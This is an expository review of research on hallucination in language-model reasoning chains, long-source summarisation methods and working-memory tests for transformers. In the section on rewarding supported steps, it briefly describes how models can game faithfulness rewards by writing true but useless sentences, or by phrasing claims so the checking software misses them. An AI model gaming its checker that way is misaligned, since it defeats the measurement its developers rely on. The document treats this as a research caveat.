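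R1 may therefore have added most of the unsupported details while writing the summary, perhaps because of habits it learned in training. Alternatively, the chains may have contained the details, and V3 may have left them out because it is better at sticking to the article. Checking the chains for phrases such as "South Korean" would help decide between these explanations, as would giving R1 an empty chain and measuring its hallucination rate again. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that reading a reasoning chain is enough to make a model hallucinate.

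Chemistry allows a more precise test, because software can check many statements about a molecule against its structure. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write a chain before they produce, describe or modify a molecule. The chains often mention functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. The researchers call a mentioned group fabricated if it is absent from the input, the model's answer and, where the task has one, the reference answer.

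In one task, about 31% of the exactly correct answers from Chem-R, an 8-billion-parameter model, followed a chain with at least one fabricated claim. To test whether such claims affect the answers, the researchers replaced functional groups with wrong ones in either the chain or the input for 669 correct responses. Changing the chain made 5.1% of the answers wrong, compared with 41.3% for changing the input. Chem-R evidently relied much more on the input than on its own statements about it.

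The chain still had some influence on the answer. In a larger set of correct responses, replacing the whole chain with one about another molecule made about 30% of the answers wrong. Some chains contain drafts of the molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of text. Replacing such a draft with a different valid structure made 11.4% of the answers wrong, twice as many as altering the names of functional groups in the same chains. By analogy, a wrong date in a draft summary may be more likely to reach the final version than a wrong remark about the source, but nobody has run this experiment on summaries.

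### How many of the statements in a chain have support

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that small reasoning models are less faithful to the source in their chains than in their answers. They gave two models questions about news articles and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check every sentence of each chain against the article. They also identified the sentences most relevant to the answer.

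| Model | Faithful answers | Chains with every key sentence faithful | Chains with every sentence faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 52.9% | 28.4% |

The gap between chains and answers is much smaller per sentence than in the table, because an answer to one of these questions is short, while a chain has many sentences and counts as unfaithful if any one of them is. In chains that led to a correct answer, 21.0% of the DeepSeek model's sentences were unfaithful. If errors were independent, a chain of only 12 such sentences would be entirely faithful about 6% of the time. For Qwen3-1.7B, 8.3% of sentences were unfaithful in chains with correct answers and 19.7% in the other chains, while 8.0% of its answers were unfaithful.

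For both models, unfaithful sentences were about twice as common in chains that led to wrong answers as in chains that led to correct ones. They may have caused the wrong answers, or difficult questions may have caused both. Nie and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to turn unfaithful statements from successful chains into new questions about the same articles. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are inflated because each question was picked from five candidates for having the most errors, but the results show that a misreading that did not harm one answer can harm another.

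Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tracked errors across more than 200,000 reasoning steps, counting each sentence as a step. Claude 4.5 labelled whether each step introduced something incorrect or unsupported, and whether errors dominated the reasoning up to that point.

| Model | Average steps per chain | Steps that introduce an error | Steps at which errors have taken over |
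|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 38.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2 | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 32.0 | 13.7% | 27.6% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because the effect of an error can outlast the step that introduced it. If the DeepSeek model's errors were independent and it never recovered from one, errors would have affected about 80% of its steps. The actual figure was 28%, so either the model often recovers or its errors cluster in a minority of chains. The labelling process took into account whether the final answer was right, so the labels are not fully independent of the outcome.

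The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained to reason, produced the longest chains and had the lowest error rate per step. Longer chains are therefore not necessarily less reliable per step, although these models differ in training as well as in chain length.

### Rewarding supported steps

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer regardless of what the chain contains. A model that misreads the source but still reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as one that reads it correctly. When Nie and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with this kind of reward, its answers became more faithful but its chains became less faithful.

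Their alternative, FaithRL, checks each sentence of the chain against the source with Vectara's HHEM. If the final answer is correct, supported sentences earn a point and unsupported ones lose a point. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain is penalized. When HHEM finds an unsupported sentence, the model also returns to the last supported one and writes a different continuation, so training can compare the two. The researchers had to add penalties for repetition because the model could otherwise collect points by writing true but useless sentences.

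In chains with correct answers, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, measured these rates, so the improvement does not depend only on the checker that supplied the rewards. But Qwen3-1.7B also generated about one-eighth as many tokens as after training on answers alone. Shorter chains may leave out the guesswork where many errors occur, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better rewards from the effect of shorter chains.

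The chemistry study comes closer to separating them. Li and colleagues measured the share of fabricated claims at four stages of one model's training.

| Stage | Fabricated claims in the chain |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After learning from worked examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also checks the chain | 4.3% |

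Rewarding correct answers alone left the rate almost unchanged. In the last stage, the reward for a response was

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,c\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{H}{100}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grounded}},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the chain contains no fabricated claims and 0 if it contains any, $H$ is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100, and $r_{\text{grounded}}$ is higher when the chain names more functional groups that pass the check. A correct answer thus earns nothing for its correctness if a single claim in the chain is fabricated. The last term discourages the model from avoiding errors by making no claims at all.

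The chains stayed about as long as before, and the model performed no worse on its chemistry tasks. Length alone therefore cannot explain the original rate of 22.6%, because chains of similar length can have a rate less than a fifth as high. Among the four models the researchers had not retrained, longer chains tended to have more fabrication, but differences in training could also have produced that pattern.

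Li and colleagues changed the reward but did not manipulate length, so their result does not show that length is harmless when the same model writes more. A longer chain can still contain more false claims in total, although at a fabrication rate of 4.3% it would need about five times as many claims to contain as many fabrications as at 22.6%.

The drop may also overstate how much the reasoning improved. The same software supplied the rewards and the final scores, and the researchers did not measure how many claims it misses, so the model may have learned to phrase some claims in ways the software does not recognise. The share of responses whose chain already contained the complete answer also rose, from 14% to 22%. A claim passes if it matches the model's own answer, so committing to an answer early makes later claims easier to get right. The researchers trained only one such model, once,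 and call the result a proof of concept.

Summarisation has no equivalent of the software that checks molecules. A developer who wanted to reward faithful chains would have to rely on a checker such as HHEM, and the model could learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

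## Reasoning over long sources

Reasoning could help most when the source is long, because the model can gather scattered facts in its reasoning chain and answer from text it has just written. But the chain also lengthens the context, and each step still depends on finding the right passage. To test whether reasoning offsets the harm from longer sources, a researcher could give one model the same facts in sources of several lengths, with reasoning on and off, and count the unsupported statements in each condition.

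No published experiment appears to have varied both source length and reasoning to measure their effect on faithfulness. Eliav varied length but not reasoning. Liu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in *HalluWorld* but compared types of question, not source lengths. Zhou and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning on conversations of very different lengths, but these included everyday chats and screenplays, which differ in much more than length. The nearest substitutes either measure something other than faithfulness or test only one length.

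### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, varied both input length and reasoning in a counting task. They scattered 1 to 20 records, such as a city's score in an audit, through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count the records. They compared 12 pairs, most of them a single model with thinking on and off. Thinking raised average accuracy in every pair, by 28 to 63 points.

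For two models, they extended the test to 100,000 tokens. The table lists average accuracy without thinking, then with thinking. The figures for the longer range are derived from the published averages for the shorter range and for all lengths combined.

| Model | 1,000 to 20,000 tokens | 25,000 to 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% → 98% | 13% → 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55% → 99% | 26% → 78% |

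Thinking helped in both ranges, but accuracy with thinking still fell by 21 points for Gemma and 48 for Qwen. The set-up caused part of Qwen's drop, because most of the longer inputs exceeded its original window of 32,768 tokens and the researchers had left YaRN off. They also capped each response at 4,096 tokens. With a single record in 100,000 tokens of text, Qwen was right in 22 of 30 trials without thinking and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached the cap, usually while repeating itself.

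Shan and colleagues also examined attention in two smaller models. Without thinking, some attention heads spread their weight over all the records at once when the model gave its count. With thinking, the model listed the records one by one, and some heads focused on the next record each time. Listing them makes counting easier, but every look-up still has to succeed, and the chance of a failure grows with the number of records, just as the chance of an error grows with the number of claims in a summary. If look-ups fail independently, accuracy with 20 records falls from 82% to 36% when the failure rate per look-up rises from 1% to 5%. However, a miscount usually means that the model missed or repeated a record, so these results provide little evidence about how often a model invents something.

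*LEAPS* (2026) tested models on recall, learning patterns from examples and tracking a changing state, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In four model families, the base models generally did as well as the thinking models or better. The thinking models had been further trained both to follow instructions and to reason, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### How long inputs shorten the chain

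A long input can also shorten a model's reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested wrote chains that were 14% to 51% shorter, and their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points. On a set of science questions, gpt-oss-120b's average chain shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%.

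The models mainly did less checking. On a set of easier maths problems, the part of Qwen3-32B's chain before its first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the part after it by 36%. The researchers then took nearly finished chains, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue them. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 added tokens. Since the chains were the same up to that point, the added text must have caused the difference.

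If long sources have the same effect, a model would check its work less as the source gets longer, even though there is more to check. But the effect may not carry over, because the Shakespeare extract was irrelevant to the problems, whereas a model has to use the source to summarise it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains were about equally long for short and long conversations.

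### Questions about whole novels

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (August 2025) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model on book-length sources. Its benchmark, HAMLET, uses 16 novels that average 101,000 tokens. The researchers split each novel into passages of 4,000 tokens. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote questions and listed the facts at three levels: the central theme, the supporting ideas and the specific details.

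The models read the whole novel and answered each question with a short summary. GPT-4o judged each summary's recall (the share of the passage's listed facts that the summary included) and faithfulness (the share of the summary's sentences that the passage supported).

The study compared a non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Each model answered 316 questions. The study reports only the differences between the two, which are shown here in points. Positive numbers favour the reasoning model.

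| Type of content | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Central theme | −4.9 | +19.4 |
| Supporting ideas | −8.9 | +13.7 |
| Specific details | −6.2 | −0.1 |
| Sentences that match no listed fact | Not applicable | +25.3 |
| All | −6.9 | +12.8 |

The reasoning model recalled less at every level, but what it wrote was more faithful overall. Its faithfulness did not improve on specific details, where the loss of recall may have mattered most. Six other models in the study included only 11% to 38% of the details. If Qwen started in that range, a 6.2-point drop would mean losing between a sixth and just over half of the details it had reported.

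Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with conversations, where reasoning improved completeness but not faithfulness. The books were much longer than the conversations, but the models and scoring also differed. A single pair of models cannot show which of these mattered, or whether reasoning itself caused the differences in results. Every source was book-length, so the study also cannot show whether reasoning reduced the effect of length.

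Another weakness of the faithfulness scores is that the judge was given only the passage behind each question, so it could mark a true statement from another chapter as unsupported. A model could therefore score higher by drawing less on other chapters, even if it invented just as much. The largest gain was for sentences that matched no listed fact, which is where material from other chapters would tend to end up.

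Using passages was reasonable because an earlier GPT-4o-based method that read the full text had a balanced accuracy of 52.9% against expert labels, close to chance, compared with 91.6% for the passage-based judge. Checking some of the unmatched sentences against the whole novel would show how much of the gain is real.

### Restating the evidence before answering

A developer can have the model copy out the relevant passages and then answer from the copy, instead of leaving it to reason freely. Suppose the tram notice is on page 40 of a 300-page transport report, and a user asks how many days Line 12 will be closed. The model first copies the sentence that gives the dates, 3 June to 28 June. It then receives only that sentence and the question, and works out that the closure lasts 26 days, counting both dates.

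This can help when a model has found a fact but fails to use it. For example, a model tested by Du and colleagues lost track of a value it had just written down. Such a mistake is much less likely with a two-sentence prompt.

The method cannot help if the model fails to find the evidence. Suppose a sentence on page 210 of the report gives a postponed reopening date of 5 July, but the model does not copy it. The second step has no access to that sentence, so the model will still answer 26 days. That answer is faithful to the copy but contradicts the report. Copying a date wrongly causes the same problem.

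Let $r$ be the chance that the copy contains everything needed, $s$ the chance of answering correctly from such a copy, and $a$ the accuracy of answering directly from the long source. Ignoring lucky guesses, restating the evidence helps when

$$r\,s > a.$$

Du and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, using school maths problems with essays inserted between the evidence and the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

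| Inserted tokens | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting added 5.6 points even with nothing inserted, so part of the benefit does not come from shortening the input. But with the longest insertion, reciting cut the loss from 35.1 points to 9.5. This strongly suggests that an intermediate step can offset most of the harm of length, at least when the evidence is easy to find, as it was here in a single block at the start of the prompt.

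The method helped GPT-4o much less on two tasks from RULER, a benchmark in which the model has to find the answer among many documents. On the harder task, reciting raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. Accuracy fell by about 8 points between those lengths with or without reciting. On the easier task, reciting made no difference at 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models because those models' failures to find the evidence made the method worse than answering directly.

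### Training a model to quote as it reasons

*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 models to quote short passages from the source in their reasoning chain whenever a step needs them. The full source stays in the context, so the model can return to anything it missed, but it is still subject to the effects of a long input.

A stronger model first wrote example reasoning chains for the Qwen models to imitate, with the evidence placed in texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, correct formatting, quotes that appeared in the known supporting facts, and quotes that gave another model enough information to answer the question. The last reward matters because an accurate quote can still leave out information the answer needs. For Qwen3-8B, adding the reward for accurate quotes lowered the average score on one benchmark from 57.5 to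 56.5, and adding the reward for sufficient quotes raised it to 58.4.

The next table shows the average score on four question-answering tasks at each length. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's. The original model's score is listed first, followed by the trained model's. Both models reason before answering, so the table compares two kinds of reasoning.

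| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.1 → 48.8 | 38.8 → 46.4 | 35.3 → 40.1 | 30.7 → 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 → 57.2 | 49.8 → 52.7 | 42.3 → 48.0 | 35.3 → 38.4 |

Training improved the average score at every length but did not make the models less sensitive to length. Between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score fell 15 points before training and 19 points after it. The extra step used with GPT-4o also raised performance without reducing the decline.

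The gains did not require longer chains. On a separate set of real documents, the trained 8B model's chains averaged 677 tokens, compared with 1,177 for the original, and its answers were slightly better. One question was which body of water is near a footballer's birthplace, Deptford in London. The original model found the expected answer, the River Thames, but kept exploring and settled on Deptford Creek. The trained model quoted the sentence that places Deptford on the Thames and answered with the Thames. The benchmark marks Deptford Creek as wrong, although the source also mentions it and a reader might well accept it.

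Jin and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, using texts that contradict well-known facts. On the simplest questions, Qwen3-8B gave the remembered fact instead of the one in the text 20.8% of the time before training and 13.1% after. These tests did not vary source length, so they cannot show whether quoting improves faithfulness more or less in long documents than in short ones.

### Chunk-and-merge and running summaries

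Developers can avoid long inputs when summarising by splitting the source into pieces. In chunk-and-merge, the model summarises each piece separately and then combines the summaries, either all at once or two at a time until one remains. In a running summary, the model summarises the first piece, then revises that summary after reading each later piece. However, in both methods the model is partly summarising its own summaries after the first step.

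A statement may therefore be rewritten several times. With eight pieces merged two at a time, each statement that survives has been rewritten four times, once in the first summary and three times in merges. If each rewriting distorts 2% of statements, about 8% will be distorted by the end.

Wan and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o on five datasets, treating each document or section as a piece. On every dataset, both methods produced less faithful summaries than a single pass over the whole source. A more elaborate method, in which the model summarised the documents in every possible order and then combined the results, was also less faithful than a single pass on every dataset.

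The running summaries also replaced the neglect of the middle with another position bias, a strong one towards recent text. The model tended either to keep its existing summary, which reflected the first document, or to switch its focus to the last one. On three datasets, nothing in the summaries matched some of the documents in between. Limited space makes such a bias likely. If each update gave half of a fixed-length summary to the newest document, after five documents the last would supply half of the summary and the first only a sixteenth.

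Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that chunk-and-merge improved the endings of long summaries. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the score for the last fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries rose by 11 points. The average over all five parts also rose, from 0.72 to 0.77, so the difference between the two studies' results is not only due to one looking at endings and the other at whole summaries.

Chunk-and-merge's overall gain is less certain than its improvement to the ending. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama's ordinary summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia sources averaged 0.75 overall and 0.67 for the last fifth. Compared with those figures, chunk-and-merge raises the score for the last fifth by 8 points but the overall average by less than 2.

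Both findings can hold because the methods were applied to different problems. Yang and colleagues asked a small model for summaries of well over a thousand words. In a single pass, the model writes the end of the summary after hundreds of words of its own text. With chunk-and-merge, it first summarises the end of the source separately, and a long final summary can keep most of the partial summaries' content.

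Wan and colleagues asked a stronger model for summaries that mostly averaged about 200 words. Summaries this short have no long ending to make more faithful, and GPT-4o already scored above 90 out of 100 on three of the datasets in a single pass. The model also had to compress the partial summaries heavily when merging them, which gave it more chances to drop conditions or blend separate facts.

This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it. The studies also used different checkers and split their sources differently, one at fixed lengths and the other at natural boundaries. Running both models on the same sources, with short and long summaries, would show whether summary length determines which method is more faithful.

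## Working memory and its direct tests

Quoting evidence and summarising in chunks both reduce how much a model has to handle at once. Researchers often compare the limit on how much it can handle to human working memory. The analogy is only partial, because a transformer can look back at its whole input and a person cannot. Some tests labelled as working memory tests also measure other abilities.

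### The psychological concept

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch described working memory as a system that both holds and manipulates information during tasks such as reasoning and comprehension. A diner who works out a 15% tip mentally has to remember the bill while finding a tenth of it, then remember that tenth while halving it and adding the two amounts.

In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan put the limit of human working memory at about four items. People can usually repeat about seven digits, partly because they group and silently rehearse them, but only about five in reverse order. Psychologists still disagree about why capacity is limited. According to one influential view, the limit comes less from storage than from difficulty controlling attention when other information interferes.

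Repeating digits is a simple span test. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that a complex span test adds other work between the items. In operation span, a person checks whether an equation such as (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 is correct, memorises a number, repeats both steps with new equations and numbers, and finally recalls all the numbers. Reading span replaces the equations with sentences that may or may not make sense. The load is the number of items to recall.

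In the $n$-back task, a person sees a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter $n$ positions earlier. Here is a 2-back sequence worked by hand.

| Position | Letter | Letters held in mind beforehand | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | None | None | No match |
| 2 | T | K | None | No match |
| 3 | K | K, T | K | Match |
| 4 | R | T, K | T | No match |
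| 5 | T | K, R | K | No match |
| 6 | R | R, T | R | Match |
| 7 | R | T, R | T | No match |

After each letter, the person has to drop the older of the two letters and add the new one. Positions 5 and 7 are lures because their letters appeared recently but at the wrong distance (three back and one back, respectively). Someone who remembers the letters but confuses their order tends to answer "match" there.

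Researchers usually score the task with a measure called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of matches the person identifies, $F$ is the share of non-matches the person wrongly calls matches, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. If $H$ is 69% and $F$ is 31%, $d'$ is $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$. Plain accuracy can mislead, because a person who never answers "match" is right on every non-match.

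### What a transformer keeps and what it has to combine

A transformer has no close counterpart to the short-term store in human working memory. The source text stays in the context word for word, so none of it fades while the model writes. The model is instead limited by how much of that text it can combine in the fixed number of layers it has for each new token.

A reasoning chain eases this limit because the model can refer back to intermediate results it has written down. The chain is therefore more like a notepad than memory in the head. A person with a notepad could do the $n$-back task for any $n$, so psychologists don't allow one. For the same reason, a test of a model's working memory has to specify whether the model can write notes before it answers.

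### What fixed depth allows, and what notes add

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it answers without generating intermediate steps. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of logic gates, including gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length.

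Suppose that five trams swap routes repeatedly over a long timetable, and a model must work out which tram ends up on which route. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before, and computer scientists widely believe that without a reasoning chain, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length of timetable. With a reasoning chain, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap, so each step needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that intermediate tokens make transformers Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation a computer program can, given enough tokens.

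These theorems concern what some transformer could do with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, therefore propose a tighter limit that is meant to predict how real models behave. They cut the input $x_1, \dots, x_n$ after any position $k$. The model processes the first part without knowing what follows, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. The answer then has to come from

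$$y = h\big(f(x_1, \dots, x_k),\; G,\; x_{k+1}, \dots, x_n,\; k\big),$$

where $f$ is a summary of the first part that is at most $a$ bits long, $G$ is a set of at most $b$ tokens picked out of the first part, and $h$ is any computation at all. A problem is easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length and every possible cut. Otherwise it is hard.

To find the item at a given position in a list, the model only has to pick out one token, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ are enough for a list of any length.

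Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s requires memory that grows with the string's length. Suppose a string of 200 digits is cut in half and, for simplicity, only a summary of the first half is available when the second half is processed. The first half can contain any number of 1s from 0 to 100. For any two of these counts, some second half would make the correct answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so the summary has to distinguish all 101 counts. That takes 7 bits, and the number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the length. Schnabel and colleagues prove that also picking out individual tokens does not remove this growth unless the number of tokens picked rises almost as fast as the length of the input.

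The researchers hypothesize that trained models can pass on only a small amount of information exactly, though they do not know why. They do not attribute the limit to a lack of space, since seven bits is tiny compared with the thousands of numbers a large model computes at each position.

The two theories also disagree about which problems are hard. A TC⁰ circuit can settle the majority question with a single gate. Conversely, tracking the five trams is easy in the bandwidth model, because they have only 120 possible arrangements and 7 bits are enough however long the timetable is. Thirty trams would need about 108 bits. In this model, the difficulty of tracking depends on the load, meaning the number of trams, and not on the length of the timetable.

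Schnabel and colleagues tested the theory by giving 100 examples of each problem at each length to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models mostly did well on the easy problems at every length, but none beat guessing on the hard ones at length 200, so long inputs alone cannot explain the failures. With hotel reviews, models were likewise far more reliable at finding the one negative review in a collection than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. A summary that says most guests liked the hotel depends on the second kind of judgment.

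Reasoning chains helped when they could be long enough. A chain of about 250 words brought modest gains on shorter inputs. With no limit on its reasoning, the reasoning model o3 performed extremely well on the hard problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well, though they sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens. The paper also proves that with a chain, a 2-bit summary and 3 selected tokens per step are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve. But the proof requires the model to write out the entire state of a simple computer after every step, which would take far too many tokens in practice.

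### The n-back task on language models

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 sequences of 24 letters at each $n$-back level from 1 to 3, one letter per message. The model's sensitivity fell to about 1 at 3-back. They had chosen 1 as the threshold for the capacity limit, so they estimated the model's capacity at about 3, close to the point where people's performance drops. GPT-4 did much better, but they did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

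This design varies load and keeps length constant, which is a strength. The model could not write notes before answering. In a "reasoning" version, it explained each answer only after giving it, so the explanation could not help with that letter, although it stayed in the context for later ones.

A poor score may also mean that the model misunderstood the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2025) examined open models of varying ability and attributed their poor scores at least partly to failures to understand the instructions or keep following them. In the sequence above, a model that drifted into comparing each letter with the previous one would miss both matches and answer "match" at position 7. Those errors would look like a memory failure even if the model applied the wrong rule perfectly.

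Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, checked for this problem in 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompts contained three solved examples and showed the correct answer to every earlier letter. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and $n$, the rule the model had been given fit its answers best. The other 14 cases involved small models at 4-back or higher. Misunderstanding therefore cannot explain most of the decline in these models, though it may explain part of the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

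The median $d'$ in Gong's tests fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models labeled 79% of adjacent lures as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches. The models could not write notes, because each line held only a letter and its answer.

In an earlier paper, Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, had suggested that the attention mechanism itself might cause the limit. If the model could not focus sharply enough on the letter $n$ back, it would read its neighbours too. Gong's later tests point to a different cause:

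- When models overlooked a true match, their most important attention heads had still focused on the right letter in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on $n$.
- Sharpening the attention of the top heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05.
- Halving the part of the model's internal representation that identified each of the other letters raised $d'$ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. For Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, it raised $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38.

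The models thus usually found the right letter, but the other letters interfered with the decision. In most cases that a model got wrong, a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a repeated letter was a match or a lure. The intervention is not a practical remedy, since the experimenter has to know which letter matters. Sharper attention did help Gollapudi and colleagues' model search 10,000 documents, but attention is not diluted much across a sequence of 24 letters.

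The architecture does not impose this limit either. A small transformer trained only on this task did worse as $n$ increased when it had one attention layer, but with two layers its $d'$ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 from 1-back to 6-back. General-purpose models have many more layers and still do worse, so their limit must come from what they learned.

### Span tests

De Langis and colleagues gave six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families a wider set of tests. The table gives the lowest and highest model scores, with rough figures for people.

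| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1-back | 76–99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that models have a larger working memory than people on most tests. But the numbers and words stay in the prompt, so a model can pass most of these tests by copying. Repeating 50 digits, for example, requires no memory in the human sense. The n-back scores are also less impressive than they look. Two-thirds of the letters in Gong and colleagues' design are non-matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would score 67% on a test with the same proportions.

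Reversing digits is a more informative test because it requires manipulating them but no more storage than repeating them in order. Qwen2-7B repeated 50 digits perfectly but failed every time to reverse 15. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast for 15 leading models, whose accuracy was nearly perfect for repetition but fell sharply for reversal. These results are consistent with a limited ability to manipulate stored information, but reversed text is also rare in training data, so lack of practice could produce the same pattern.

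It is well established that language models can store more than people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) ran classic memory experiments on both and found that the models remembered more, even when told to imitate people. Oh and Linzen (2026) name stronger short-term memory as one reason recent models have become worse at explaining how people read.

### A working-memory test that varies length

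In *Evaluating Language Model Context Windows*, Dsouza, Glaze and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with SWiM (Snorkel Working Memory), which asks questions about single stories in a large collection. They filled the context window to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% with other stories and varied the position of the story that contained the answer. Most models did worse as the window filled up or when that story was not near the start or end. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well despite the extra stories.

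Although SWiM is called a working memory test, it varies only the length of the context and the position of the answer, not how much the model must keep in mind at once. Each question can be answered in a few words with one fact from one story, so the model has little to hold or manipulate. The test therefore measures effective context length on a look-up task. The researchers did not compare answers with and without notes.

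They also treated the problem as one of position in their proposed remedy, which was to shuffle the stories, ask the same question several times, and keep the answer most similar to the others. This raised accuracy by 17 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 24 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the story was in an unfavourable position.

### Interference from outdated values

Real documents often give several values for the same thing. A patient's notes might record a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and a summary should give 125 as the current value. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) explains that psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts recall of newer information, and retroactive interference when newer information disrupts recall of older information.

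Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference with a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". The stream mixed updates to different categories, and at the end the model had to give the latest value for each one. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, but more slowly in larger models. In people, such interference usually levels off.

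With moderate interference, models mostly gave outdated values, usually recent ones at first and then values from further back. These answers appear in the source but are wrong as statements of the current value. With heavy interference, models increasingly gave values that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The same kind of failure can therefore lead models to misreport the source and, as interference increases, to invent facts.

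More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second test that kept prompt length constant. Every prompt contained 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, and they varied how many categories the model had to report the latest value for. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when it reported two categories and less than 5% accurate when it reported all 46. This is strong evidence that load affects accuracy separately from input length, although reporting more categories also made the output longer, which may have contributed.

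Among 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), but context window length did not (p = 0.89). Developers therefore should not expect a longer window to help a model keep track of more changing values.

Wang and Sun also lengthened each value from one word to ten by joining words together, and every model's accuracy fell below 40%. They interpret this as evidence that updates, categories and longer values all use up a single capacity. The drop for longer values could have a simpler explanation. If an answer counts only when the whole value is right, a model that gets each word right 91% of the time would get a ten-word value right only 39% of the time.

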